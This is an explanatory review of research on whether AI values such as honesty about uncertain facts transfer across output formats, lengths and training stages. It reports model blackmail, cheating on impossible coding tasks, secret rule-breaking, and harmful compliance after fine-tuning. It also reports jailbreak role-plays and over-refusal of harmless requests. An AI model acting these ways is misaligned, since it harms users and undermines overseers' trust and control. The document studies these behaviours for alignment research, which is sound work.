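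Values are also harder than facts in one respect, because the answer to a factual question is the same in all four formats, whereas honesty may require a sentence in chat and an empty field in JSON. Honesty about doubt may be especially tied to format. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much models' internal directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts changed with the prompt format. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the typical score was between 0.94 and 0.97 in three model families. The least stable concepts were mostly about how a response is produced and presented, including wordiness and calibration (matching confidence to the evidence). Even so, one of the least stable pairs scored around 0.9, so a model probably doesn't need to learn calibration from scratch in each format.

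### Consistency training

A developer can also train for agreement directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contained something that should make no difference, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a role-play meant to extract harmful instructions. They call the plain prompt "clean" and the altered one "wrapped". The simpler of their two methods works like this:

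1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its answer, *y*.
2. Keep the pair only if that answer is good. For harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept cases where the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the wrapped one.
3. Show the model the wrapped prompt and train it to produce *y*, as in ordinary demonstration training.

The only difference is that the model supplies its own examples. They therefore never come from an older, weaker model, and a developer who changes the rules can generate new ones.

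On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model's internal states, instead of its words, to match those from the clean prompt. This was about as good at stopping models from adopting users' mistaken opinions but much weaker against the attacks. In a small Gemma model, training the words to match pushed the internal states for the two prompts further apart, so matching outputs don't prove that a model reaches its answers in the same way.

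Irpan and colleagues varied the prompt but kept the form of the answer the same. To use the method across output formats, a developer would have to convert each saved answer before training on it. In the museum example, the chat reply "probably 1974, but the museum should check" can't go into a four-digit field. A person or another model has to identify the decision behind the reply (this date is too doubtful to state as fact) and work out what that decision requires in JSON. The trained model should make the same decision in every format but adapt how it expresses it, since a model that learned to ignore the format altogether would write a sentence in the date field.

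The greatest danger in training a model to answer consistently across formats is that it will repeat its wrong answers in all of them. Suppose a model faces 1,000 doubtful dates. It handles 800 honestly in chat and 400 honestly in JSON, and 30 of those 400 are dates it got wrong in chat. A tester comparing the two formats would find 460 disagreements, with only chat right in 430 and only JSON right in 30. Now suppose the developer trains the JSON answers to match chat without checking them. JSON improves from 400 to 800, but it loses the 30 dates that only it had handled honestly. The tester would now find no disagreements, even though both formats make the same 200 errors.

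Filtering prevents much of this, but a filter can only remove errors it can detect. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a model consistently unsafe, and they still relied on people to design the filters. The museum model's chat answers would need checking against the sources, not only against the model's own assessment of them.

### A worked data set

Suppose a developer wants to teach honesty about doubtful facts and writes 500 dilemmas. Each prompt includes two sources that disagree, so that the doubt doesn't depend on what the model remembers. Each dilemma has a matched case in which the sources agree and a plain answer is right. The developer then writes both versions in five formats.

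| Format | Sources disagree | Sources agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | Give the likelier date and say that it is doubtful | Give the date |
| JSON record | Leave the date empty and fill in the rest | Fill in the date |
| Report | Hedge this date in the body and the summary | State the date in both |
| Email by tool call | Ask the museum before sending | Send the email |
| Code that prints museum labels | Leave the date unset and explain why in a comment | Set the date |

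Each version also comes in three lengths, averaging 100, 400 and 2,500 tokens including the prompt. A long JSON record might have a hundred fields, only one of them doubtful. With the three lengths, there are 500 × 5 × 3 = 7,500 examples of the dilemmas and another 7,500 matched cases. At an average of 1,000 tokens per example, the whole set is 15 million tokens.

The rival set contains 7,500 different dilemmas, all as chats, with 7,500 matched cases. To keep the cost equal, these chats must also average 1,000 tokens. (Many chats are shorter. At 300 tokens each, the same budget would buy 25,000 dilemmas and their matched cases, which makes the rival stronger.)

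For the comparison to be fair, each example in the mixed set needs equal weight. Demonstration training adds up its loss over tokens, so the long reports would otherwise supply 83% of the training signal and the short records about 3%. Equal weighting would not fix the imbalance within a report, where a few words about one date are still outnumbered by 2,000 others, so the developer might give those words extra weight.

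The mixed set helps most when the format is new. If the habit is tied to the combination of chat and doubt, the toy model of weights predicts hedging in an unseen format 95% of the time after training on five formats, compared with 73% after training on one, even with matched cases in both sets. The mixed set also shows the model that honesty can mean leaving a field empty or not sending an email, which chats alone would not demonstrate.

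Using 500 dilemmas fifteen times each in varied formats covers less subject matter than using 7,500 different dilemmas. Suppose doubtful facts come in 1,000 equally common kinds, such as disputed dates, doses read from a faded label and secondhand quotations. If the developer picks dilemmas at random, 500 would cover about 39% of the kinds, while 7,500 would cover nearly all of them. The model would also see each of the 500 situations fifteen times and might start to memorise them.

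A compromise looks better than either set. Liu and colleagues got about half the benefit of full rewriting by rewriting a tenth of their questions. A developer could write about 3,100 dilemmas, put a tenth of them into all fifteen combinations of format and length, and leave the others as chats. That makes roughly 7,500 examples, and the dilemmas would cover about 95% of the kinds of dilemma. The developer could instead write 7,500 different dilemmas and give each one a random format and length, so that every combination gets about 500 examples. This keeps the full range of subjects and prevents the model from linking a subject to a format. It loses the matched versions of each dilemma, which consistency training needs but ordinary demonstration training may not. Nobody appears to have compared these designs for training a value.

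### Costs and formats nobody foresaw

Training a value more widely can make a model too cautious. After training on matching words, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. After training on internal states, it answered 88.3%, but attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time instead of 5.7%. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left harmless requests out of the training data and expect that adding them would reduce the problem. The matched cases serve this purpose in the museum's data set. They have to appear in every format, because if they appeared only in chat, the model could learn that leaving a date field empty is always safe.

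The model may also become worse at following formats, for instance by leaving a required field empty. The training examples therefore need to include records that don't allow empty values, where the honest response is to report the problem outside the record. However, *FMBench* (2026) notes that hard constraints on format can damage the quality of the content, especially when an output mixes prose with data fields. If a developer rewards only valid JSON, the model could learn to fill fields with guesses.

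Formats that nobody listed are the hardest problem. The children in Kerr and Booth's study succeeded at a distance between the two they had practised, and varied practice helped only when the practice distances lay on either side of the test distance. Output formats don't lie along a line, so it is hard to tell whether a new one is "between" a report and an email. A spreadsheet formula that calculates the mill's age from its closing date has something in common with both code and a data field, so the training might transfer to it. A spoken museum guide that reads dates aloud, with no screen for a footnote, has less in common with any of the five formats.

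Other training may also have taught the model the opposite behavior in the new format, for example through thousands of completed spreadsheets full of numbers stated without caveats. Developers could look for such formats in their capability training data and add to each a few examples where the right answer is uncertain. In other formats, the model would have to work out for itself what honesty requires, and documents that explain the reasons for a value might help with that more than training on another format.

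## How the order of training stages and the reward affect transfer

A model usually goes through pretraining, then perhaps training on documents that explain a value, then demonstrations, and finally RL, so a great deal of other training follows the documents. The reasons for this order are mostly practical. The documents resemble pretraining text, so training on them is placed next to pretraining, and a model has to be able to hold a conversation or call a tool before anyone can usefully score its attempts in RL.

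Value training could come at almost any stage. Early value training may shape the model before it has learned to act as an assistant in any particular format, but later stages have more chances to undo it. When value training comes late, little training follows that could undo it, but it may change the model's behavior only in the formats it uses. A value therefore carries over to a format only if value training changes the model's behavior in that format and later training doesn't undo the change.

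### How early the documents should come

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes situations and behave well. Each test question offered two actions, one misaligned. Before any chat training, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them chose it 9% of the time. After demonstrations and preference training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% and 9%.

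The timing of the documents made little difference to the finished models. The final rate was 13.2% when Tice and colleagues spread the documents through all of pretraining, and 15.2% when they added them only in the last 1%, using about a tenth as many. A developer could therefore train an existing model on the documents and lose little. However, every test question was multiple choice, and the models had practised on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the effect might not have appeared in a task such as writing an email. The models also had no RL, so the effect might not have survived that last stage of an ordinary pipeline.

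Introducing safety material at the very beginning of pretraining may not be best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on safe text and then, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, added refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers. Both before and after chat training, the models given this material from 20% or 60% complied with the fewest harmful requests in ordinary use, although they had seen less of it than the model given it from the start. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. An early start also worked best with a text-generation method that avoids continuations the model is likely to flag as unsafe. The best time to start depended on how people would use the model and what training came next. These tests measured refusal, which may not behave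 like other values.

### Four snapshots of a small Claude model

Neither of these experiments included RL after training on the documents, so Kutasov and colleagues prepared four snapshots of a small Claude model, each with a different training history.

| Snapshot | Document training | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | General chat and agentic data, mostly harmless tasks such as maths and coding |
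| 2 | Documents about the constitution | The same general data |
| 3 | Documents about the constitution | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Documents about the constitution | Answers to users' questions about the model's values and beliefs |

They then ran RL on all four snapshots, using only environments that targeted harmlessness. During the run, they tested the models on the fictional ethical dilemmas, the constitution and a broader automated audit. The snapshots that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving well.

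Only the first two snapshots isolate the effect of the documents. The third and fourth also change the demonstrations, and no snapshot had the better demonstrations without the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the two reinforce each other or just add up. The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% with constitutional documents and stories came from a separate experiment, so we can't use it to estimate how much blackmail would remain after RL.

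Putting documents before RL plausibly helps because RL can reward only what the model actually does. If a model almost never declines to blackmail the engineer, there is little good behaviour to reinforce. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a shortened version of their usual post-training on a small model, misconduct in the agentic dilemmas fell only slightly and stopped falling early. Documents that make good conduct more common at the start would give RL more of it to reinforce. Barzdukas and colleagues' proof also supports this order, since it implies that when two policies earn equal reward, the one that starts with more weight extends its lead.

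The finished Claude models offer some evidence about a full pipeline, which includes much more than harmlessness training. Anthropic used these methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 showed no misconduct in the dilemmas even though it had not trained on similar ones. But Anthropic changed its training data, environments and rewards at the same time, so this result can't be attributed to the documents alone.

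### OpenAI's documents about aligned AIs

OpenAI got a much less encouraging result. Its researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs. A third copy got no extra documents. They then trained all three with demonstrations and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

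On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original work. In chat, the two models with extra documents scored about the same on five of seven tests. The model with good documents scored better on a blackmail scenario, and the model with bad documents scored better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the model without extra documents on every chat test. On agentic tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

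Surprisingly, documents about misbehaving AIs can help. Tice and colleagues saw a similar effect, where a model with such documents spread through its pretraining behaved better after chat training than the ordinary model. OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad AI behaviour might make alignment more salient, so that later training teaches good behaviour more easily. If so, the model may have learned more from the documents about what the issues are than about which side to take.

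The value seemed to fade from multiple choice to chat to agentic work, but the subject changed along with the format, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Tice and colleagues had generated the documents from one set of the multiple-choice questions, so those tests closely matched the training. On a second set, drawn from a textbook, the gap was already smaller even though the format was identical. The chat and agentic tests covered subjects still further from the documents.

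### Why the two results differ

The two companies' experiments differed in almost everything that might matter.

| | Small Claude model | Model the size of o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of the constitution and of Claude's character | Scenarios in which an AI chooses the aligned action |
| Training afterwards | Demonstrations, then RL aimed at harmlessness | Demonstrations and RL on maths, coding and reasoning |
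| Agentic tests | Dilemmas involving blackmail and similar misconduct | Secret rule-breaking and cheating on code |

Blackmail is the only subject that both companies tested, and good documents helped in both cases. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in RL environments that reward cheating. The companies' results therefore seem to conflict partly because they measured different things.

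The content of the documents probably matters as well. Tice and colleagues' documents do give the AI's reasons for rejecting the bad option, so a lack of reasons doesn't explain the difference. But they describe many different AIs, whereas Anthropic's describe the character that the model itself is supposed to have. A similar link to the model helped in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, where documents that presented compassion as typical of AI assistants made a model more compassionate than documents that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI.

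The later training may be the most important difference. Anthropic's RL rewarded the same sort of behaviour that the documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems, whatever the model's values. Baines and colleagues tested a case similar to OpenAI's with their trading clerks. In the last stage of training, following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew always led to the same answer. When this stage used demonstrations, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points on later cases where the two rules disagreed. When it used RL without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, and nearly all the models came to choose the cheapest crew in a small majority of those cases. RL with written reasoning only slightly reduced the documents' moderate effect.

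This experiment used one model and an invented task, but it makes OpenAI's result less surprising. RL that neither rewards nor penalizes a value can still weaken it, if the model more naturally gets the reward in some other way. Two experiments would help settle this: training on Anthropic's documents and then doing RL on maths and coding alone, and training on Tice and colleagues' documents and then doing RL on harmlessness.

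### Rewarding good traits during RL

A developer can put the value into the RL reward instead of relying on an earlier stage. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote synthetic conversations to bring out fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm, in twelve areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good reply. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. A good reply withdraws the claim, invents no new citations and offers only what the user could check.

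These conversations replaced 5% of the usual RL data, and a comparison model spent the same amount of computation on the usual data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. On 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, the new model did better on 44, with an average gain over all 53 of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and so were three losses. (Scores on such evaluations tend to rise and fall together across models, so this is less evidence than 44 separate successes would be.)

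In a further experiment, a model's 5% contained only health conversations. This model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its scores were an average of 11.3 points higher across all 19. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Conversely, a model whose 5% contained no health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

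In the most informative control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the beneficial reward improved significantly on seven. Improvement evidently required giving the model more reward for handling subjects such as doubtful trials or risky firmware updates well, not just practice at discussing them.

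The model with the beneficial reward scored 30.5% on a hard coding benchmark, against 23.4% for the comparison model, and it isn't obvious why better values would improve coding that much. Training runs can differ by chance, which might explain some of the model's gains elsewhere. But if chance were the main cause of those gains, the control model, trained with the helpfulness reward, would have been about as likely to show them.

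Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. In cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, which are harder for a model to recognise as tests, though the average gain there was smaller, at 3.6 points.

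These results suggest that the model learned more than very narrow habits, because a model that had learned only to withdraw doubtful medical claims would probably not stop cheating on code. The results fit better with a change of character, like emergent misalignment in reverse, or with an element shared by both tasks, as broad as not misleading people.

The results are less clear about formats, because the experiments isolate changes of subject much better than changes of format. The training examples were conversations, and some of the evaluations involved tools or code, so the format often changed. The model became less deceptive in using tools without any beneficial-trait training on tool use, although part of that gain came from refusals, which rose by 16 points on the test. But none of the controls held the subject constant while changing the format. Dividing the average outside gain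 by the gain on new conversations gives about 0.45, but this figure mixes changes of subject, format and scoring method, so it isn't a transfer ratio for any one of them.

OpenAI's two projects used some of the same kinds of agentic tests, including impossible coding tasks and tests of scheming. Training on documents before RL made no difference on average in these tests, but a small amount of reward during RL did. The models and training mixtures differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a value is more likely to transfer to agentic work when the last long stage of training rewards it.

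### Training that wears a value away

Developers often fine-tune a finished model to make it better at a particular job, and this may damage its values even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary examples of web browsing or coding and then gave them harmful tasks, such as spreading misinformation. The table gives the web-browsing results before and after fine-tuning.

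| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

All three models completed many more harmful tasks, but only Llama refused fewer. A model that can barely use a website will fail at most tasks, harmful or not, so part of the increase probably reflects new ability rather than lost values. The coding results are stronger evidence of lost values because refusals fell in all five models tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from refusing 20% of harmful coding tasks to refusing 3%.

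The change appeared largely in the first words of a reply, where Qi and colleagues had found most of the effect of safety training. After fine-tuning, Llama assigned much more probability to openings that start the task. When Hahm and colleagues began its replies with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. An automatic search then found openings that restored many refusals with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. This resembles the cue explanation, but these openings were chosen because they produce refusals, so using one comes close to telling the model to refuse.

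Ordinary chat training can also weaken the effect of document training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a model scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals after document training, and another scored 40% after training on question-and-answer pairs. After both were trained on 2,500 unrelated chat examples, they scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000, both scored 52%. The document-trained model lost most of its lead over the first 2,500 examples. Over the next 2,500, both models improved and the question-and-answer model caught up. The later examples may simply have made both models better at answering questions, which the test also rewards.

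The paper also found that RL for general helpfulness, scored by another model, did not reduce compassion the way ordinary demonstrations did. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, demonstrations preserved more of the documents' effect than RL did. This may be because their demonstrations fitted the charter, while the animal experiment used general chat. What the examples or rewards favour seems to matter more than whether training uses RL or demonstrations.

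Baines and colleagues found another sign of partial erosion. After training only on examples that fitted both rules, their charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. When 2% of the examples favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter less and less as the extra cost rose. A model might therefore still follow a partly eroded value when doing so requires little sacrifice. The museum's model could keep hedging dates in chat, which takes a few words, but stop holding back emails, which leaves an order unfinished.

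### Safety training that lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found much less erosion. The tasks were mostly legitimate requests that an agent could carry out harmfully. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. Afterwards, it asked for the dose. This task closely resembles the museum's plaque order.

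Plaut trained four open models on pairs of better and worse attempts at such tasks, using safety to rank the attempts, or helpfulness, or both. The measure of how much safety survived was

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

The effect of one training stage can largely survive the next, depending on the order. On average, 84% of the gain from safety training lasted through later helpfulness training. In the opposite order, an average of only between 4% and 11% of the helpfulness gain lasted. To illustrate the calculation with invented scores, suppose a model reaches 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.34 after safety followed by helpfulness. The safety gain is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and 2.34 − 1.5 = 0.84 of it remains, so the persistence is 0.84 ÷ 1 = 0.84, or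 84%.

Plaut suggests that safe behaviour may already have been close to the best nearby strategy for helpfulness. An agent that gathers information and offers the user clear options usually scores full marks for safety and two out of three for helpfulness, so rewarding helpfulness creates only limited pressure to change this behaviour. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply weak, but could not rule this out. The models were small, and all the evidence comes from one benchmark.

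The format of the safety training may be an important difference between Plaut's experiment and Hahm and colleagues'. Plaut did the safety training on agentic tasks, the same format as the later training and the tests, while Hahm and colleagues used models that their developers had already safety-trained, probably mostly on chat. Plaut found that such training had barely carried over to agentic tasks, since all 19 open models tested beforehand tended to act at the first opportunity without checking. Later training may therefore weaken values most easily in formats where they were weak from the start. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two experiments also differed in their training methods and in the kinds of request they used.

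### Blocked, interleaved and gradual orders

A developer with a fixed amount of value data has to decide when in training to use it. In a blocked order, all the value training comes before or after the other training. In an interleaved order, the two are mixed throughout. In a gradual order, the mixture or the difficulty changes step by step.

A simple calculation shows when the choice should matter. Let *v* be the strength of a value, from 0 to 1. Each value example closes a fraction *a* of the remaining gap to 1, and each ordinary example removes a fraction *b* of whatever strength there is. If a share *p* of the examples concern the value and they are well mixed, *v* settles where gains and losses balance:

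v = p·a ÷ (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 training examples concern the value, with *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.00002. If the value examples come first, the final strength is about 15%. If they are mixed in throughout, it is 72%, and if they come last, it is 99%. The order matters only to the extent that ordinary examples erode the value. If they don't, so that *b* is zero, all three orders give 99%.

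The erosion can also differ between formats. If the ordinary training consists of coding with tools, *b* might be 0.00002 for agentic work and zero for chat. Putting the value examples first would then leave 99% of the value in chat and 15% in agentic work. A developer who tested only chat would conclude that the value had survived.

Putting value training last looks best in this calculation because the formula omits how the last stage changes the model's other behavior. Plaut's models lost nearly all their helpfulness gains when safety training came after helpfulness training. Customers may also fine-tune the model again, so the developer's last stage is seldom the final one.

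There is fairly good evidence that order matters when training skills. In people, for example, random practice has an advantage over blocked practice. In machine learning, Sam and colleagues cite successes with curricula in areas such as question answering and RL, often moving from easier to harder examples. Neither line of research shows what order would make a value transfer across output formats and lengths.

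The evidence on values covers only parts of the question. Plaut compared training on safety and helpfulness together with training on them in separate blocks, in both orders. The combined training gave no better compromise between the two, although some attempts in the data scored highly on both. But it ranked each attempt by its average score rather than alternating between safety and helpfulness examples, and it had much less data. Tice and colleagues compared documents spread through pretraining with documents placed at the end. This is close to comparing interleaved with blocked training, except that the spread version had about ten times as many documents. Jagadeesh and colleagues got good results from mixing their conversations, which made up 5% of the RL data, into the rest, but did not test putting them all at the beginning or all at the end.

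Sam and colleagues' delayed starts come closest to a gradual order for training values, but they involve a single switch from one kind of data to another. Moving gradually between formats would be more useful for transfer. The museum's model might begin with chats about doubtful dates, continue with similar chats in which an email tool is available but not needed, then draft emails for the museum to check, and finally decide for itself whether to send them. Each step would keep most of the features of the one before, which should help if transfer depends on shared features. The model might also forget what it learned from the chats while training on emails, so some chats would have to stay in the mixture. Nobody appears to have compared such a sequence with the same examples in random order.

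## How to test whether a value holds across formats

A developer choosing between such training orders needs a test that distinguishes a model that is honest in every format from one that is honest only in some. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested children's honesty in the 1920s, and they argued about the results for more than fifty years.

### Children with a chance to cheat

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave 33 tests of honesty, helpfulness and self-control to 10,865 American children, mostly aged about 10 to 14, and published the first results in 1928. In one kind of honesty test, children marked their own work with an answer key after the researchers had secretly copied their answers. Other tests took place at home, at play and in athletics. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) gives the average correlation between any two tests as about 0.20. At that correlation, a child's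 score on one test accounts for 4% of the variation in scores on another (0.20² = 0.04).

Hartshorne and May concluded that children have no general trait of honesty, only separate habits of behaving honestly in particular situations. This is close to Thorndike's identical elements theory, and they did the work at Teachers College, where Thorndike taught.

Other researchers found more generality in the same project's data. Maller used a check that Charles Spearman had devised for intelligence tests. If a single factor causes all the correlations among four tests, r₁₂ × r₃₄ should equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. The character measures fitted this pattern well enough to suggest a common factor. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable honesty tests and found that one component accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation. Burton concluded that children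 differ in a general tendency to be honest, but agreed with Hartshorne and May that children can't be sorted into the honest and the dishonest.

Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley argued in 1983 that the correlation of 0.20 was low largely because a single test is an unreliable measure. If any two tests correlate at *r*, then the totals from two separate sets of *k* tests correlate at

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

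The formula assumes that each test has a variance of 1 and each pair of tests has a covariance of *r*. The variance of a total of *k* tests is then k + k(k − 1)r, because it is the sum of *k* variances and k(k − 1) covariances. The covariance between two such totals is k²r, and dividing this by the variance gives R, the correlation between the totals. With r = 0.20, R is 0.56 for five tests, 0.71 for ten and 0.83 for twenty. Hartshorne and May's data roughly fit this pattern. Their set of copying tests correlated at 0.52 with a set of tests of other classroom cheating, which is about what the formula gives for four tests on each side.

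Both sets took place in classrooms, though, so the 0.52 doesn't show that honesty in class carries over to the sports field. Similarly, asking a model a hundred honesty questions in chat would produce a very reliable score, but that score wouldn't show whether the model is honest when it fills in data fields.

Adding tests also makes a child's average easier to predict, but not any single act. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Fleeson concludes that both sides of the debate were right, because traits are poor predictors of what a person does at a given moment but good predictors of how that person acts over a long stretch. The museum cares about the single act because it is about to have a plaque engraved.

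### Correlations among alignment evaluations

Jagadeesh and colleagues, whose RL on beneficial traits improved many evaluations, did a similar analysis on OpenAI's existing models. They scored 13 models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of things like deception, cheating on code and factual accuracy, then measured how similarly each pair of evaluations ranked the models. The mean rank correlation was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, the mean nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the real figure is small but unlikely to be chance. The mean correlation dropped to 0.063 when they removed the part of each score that followed general ability in science, maths and coding.

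Combining the evaluations gives a more reliable result than these low numbers suggest. With r = 0.107 and k = 33, the formula gives an R of about 0.80, so a second set of 33 similar evaluations should rank the models in much the same order. With ability removed, R is still about 0.69.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, known as the first principal component. It explained 28.2% of the variation. With only 13 models, however, even shuffled scores gave a first component of 15.3% to 20.8%, so the result doesn't mean that 28% of alignment is general. If every pair of evaluations correlated at 0.107 and there were many more models, the figure would be (1 + 32 × 0.107) ÷ 33, or 13%. The difference between 13% and 28.2% probably comes partly from the small number of models and partly from groups of evaluations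 that rank models similarly. For example, two tests of whether a model notices missing information ranked the models alike, though two tests of reward hacking did not.

The component had some predictive power. When the researchers built it from all but one evaluation, it predicted the models' ranking on the remaining one with an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after removing the effect of ability.

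A weak general disposition would produce this pattern, but so would unrelated habits that the evaluations happen to share. If one disposition accounted for about 11% of the variation in every evaluation and the rest were specific to each, any two evaluations would correlate at about 0.107. Now suppose there are only 1,000 unrelated habits, and each evaluation depends on 107 of them picked at random. Any two evaluations would share about 11.4 habits on average, and 11.4 ÷ 107 is also about 0.107. The totals would be just as reliable, and a first component would still appear. The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about intelligence tests in 1916, and it applies equally to the common factors that Maller and Burton found in children.

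The models are also less independent of one another than the children from 23 communities were. If OpenAI improved its training data for both honesty and refusals between generations, the newer models would do better on both evaluations, and the scores would correlate even if neither kind of training affected the other.

There is a more basic reason why these correlations can't settle whether a value holds across formats. Croom separates the claim that one trait holds up in different situations from the claim that people with one virtue tend to have the others. OpenAI's evaluations differ in the value they test as well as in format, so they bear more on the second claim. A correlation also compares how models rank, so it can miss a drop that affects all of them. Suppose three models are honest 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in chat, and 50%, 40% and 30% of the time in data fields. The correlation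 is 1, even though each model's honesty rate has fallen by 40 percentage points. A tester has to compare one model across formats to see that loss, and then change the training to find its cause.

### Sixty cells

A suitable test would cover every combination of five values, four output formats and three lengths. The values might be honesty about doubt, care for people in distress, fairness, confidentiality, and staying within what the user has authorised. The formats can be the museum's chat reply, JSON record, report and email sent by a tool call. The lengths might be roughly 100, 500 and 3,000 words. That makes 60 combinations, and 200 prompts for each would make 12,000 in total.

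Data records tend to be short and reports long, so a simple comparison can't distinguish a loss caused by format from one caused by length. The crossed test therefore includes two-paragraph reports, records with hundreds of fields, and 3,000-word emails, which are unusual but realistic as museum newsletters. Each output should contain only one scored decision, because otherwise the long outputs would have more chances to fail, and the position of that decision should vary. Every prompt also needs a matched version in which the value isn't at stake, to catch a model that hedges everything.

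Suppose the model is honest in 80% of short chat replies and 60% of short JSON records. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. The true gap is then probably somewhere between 11 and 29 points, which is enough to establish a loss but leaves its size quite uncertain. Pooling all five values gives 1,000 prompts on each side and brings the standard error down to 2 points, at the cost of hiding any differences between values.

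These figures assume 200 independent prompts. If the tester wrote 20 templates and filled each with ten sets of details, results within a template would tend to be similar. Even a correlation of 0.1 within templates would raise the standard error from 4.5 to about 6.2 points. Using the same 200 situations in both formats can lower the standard error. It would fall to about 3.8 points if the situations were independent and the model's results on the two versions of each correlated at 0.3. Comparing each of the 45 cells outside chat with its chat counterpart, at the usual 5% threshold, would produce about two statistically significant gaps even if no real ones existed.

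### What each explanation predicts

One run of the test shows where a value is lost but not why. To find out why, the developer has to train several copies of the same model and test them all. The first copy gets only neutral chats, and the second gets value training in chat. The third gets the same value training after documents that explain the reasons for each value, and the fourth gets it with some of the chats rewritten as JSON records. The tester then tests the second copy again with a cue restored in each prompt, such as a mention that a local historian will rely on the record. Each copy needs several training runs, because two runs of the same recipe can give different results.

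The table gives the result that each explanation predicts in its plainest form.

| | Separate habits | Value learned but not called up | Principle never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| After value training in chat | Scores fall steadily as format and length move away from the training chats | Scores depend on whether a familiar cue is present, however similar the format looks | Scores are high where the trained response fits and low where the value requires another, even in chat |
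| Cue restored in the prompt | The trained response may return where it fits, but no new response appears | Scores rise sharply, including where training never showed the right response | Little change |
| Reasons taught through documents | Little change outside chat | Little change, unless the documents supply the missing cue | Scores rise in every format |
| JSON records added to training | A large rise in JSON and smaller ones in formats that resemble it | A rise wherever the same cue occurs, such as in other tasks where nobody asks a question | A rise in every format, if the new examples rule out the narrower rule |

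The row on restored cues is the most useful for testing the second explanation, provided that the first copy gets the same reminders, since the reminders might work simply as instructions. This comparison uses four scores instead of two, so its standard error can reach 7 points in a single cell. The tester would probably have to pool results across values to detect anything smaller than a very large effect.

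A broad rise after adding JSON is compatible with both a newly learned principle and a loose version of the habits explanation, because in the toy model of weights, a second training format raised hedging even in unseen formats. The documents distinguish between the two better because they explain the value without demonstrating any response in the new formats. The developer would have to keep worked cases in JSON, reports and emails out of the documents, since including them would turn the documents into format training.

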